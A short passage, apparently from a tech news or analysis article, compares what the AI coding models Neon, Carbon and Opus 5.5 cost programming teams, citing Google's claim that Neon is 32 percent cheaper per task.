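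Neon's price may matter more to a programming team than one or two places in a ranking. Google says Neon costs 32 percent less per task than Carbon at the default setting. Carbon was half the price of Opus 5.5 per token when it came out, but since 1 December the two have cost the same, so a team that chooses Carbon over Opus 5.5 for coding now has to believe that it writes better code.
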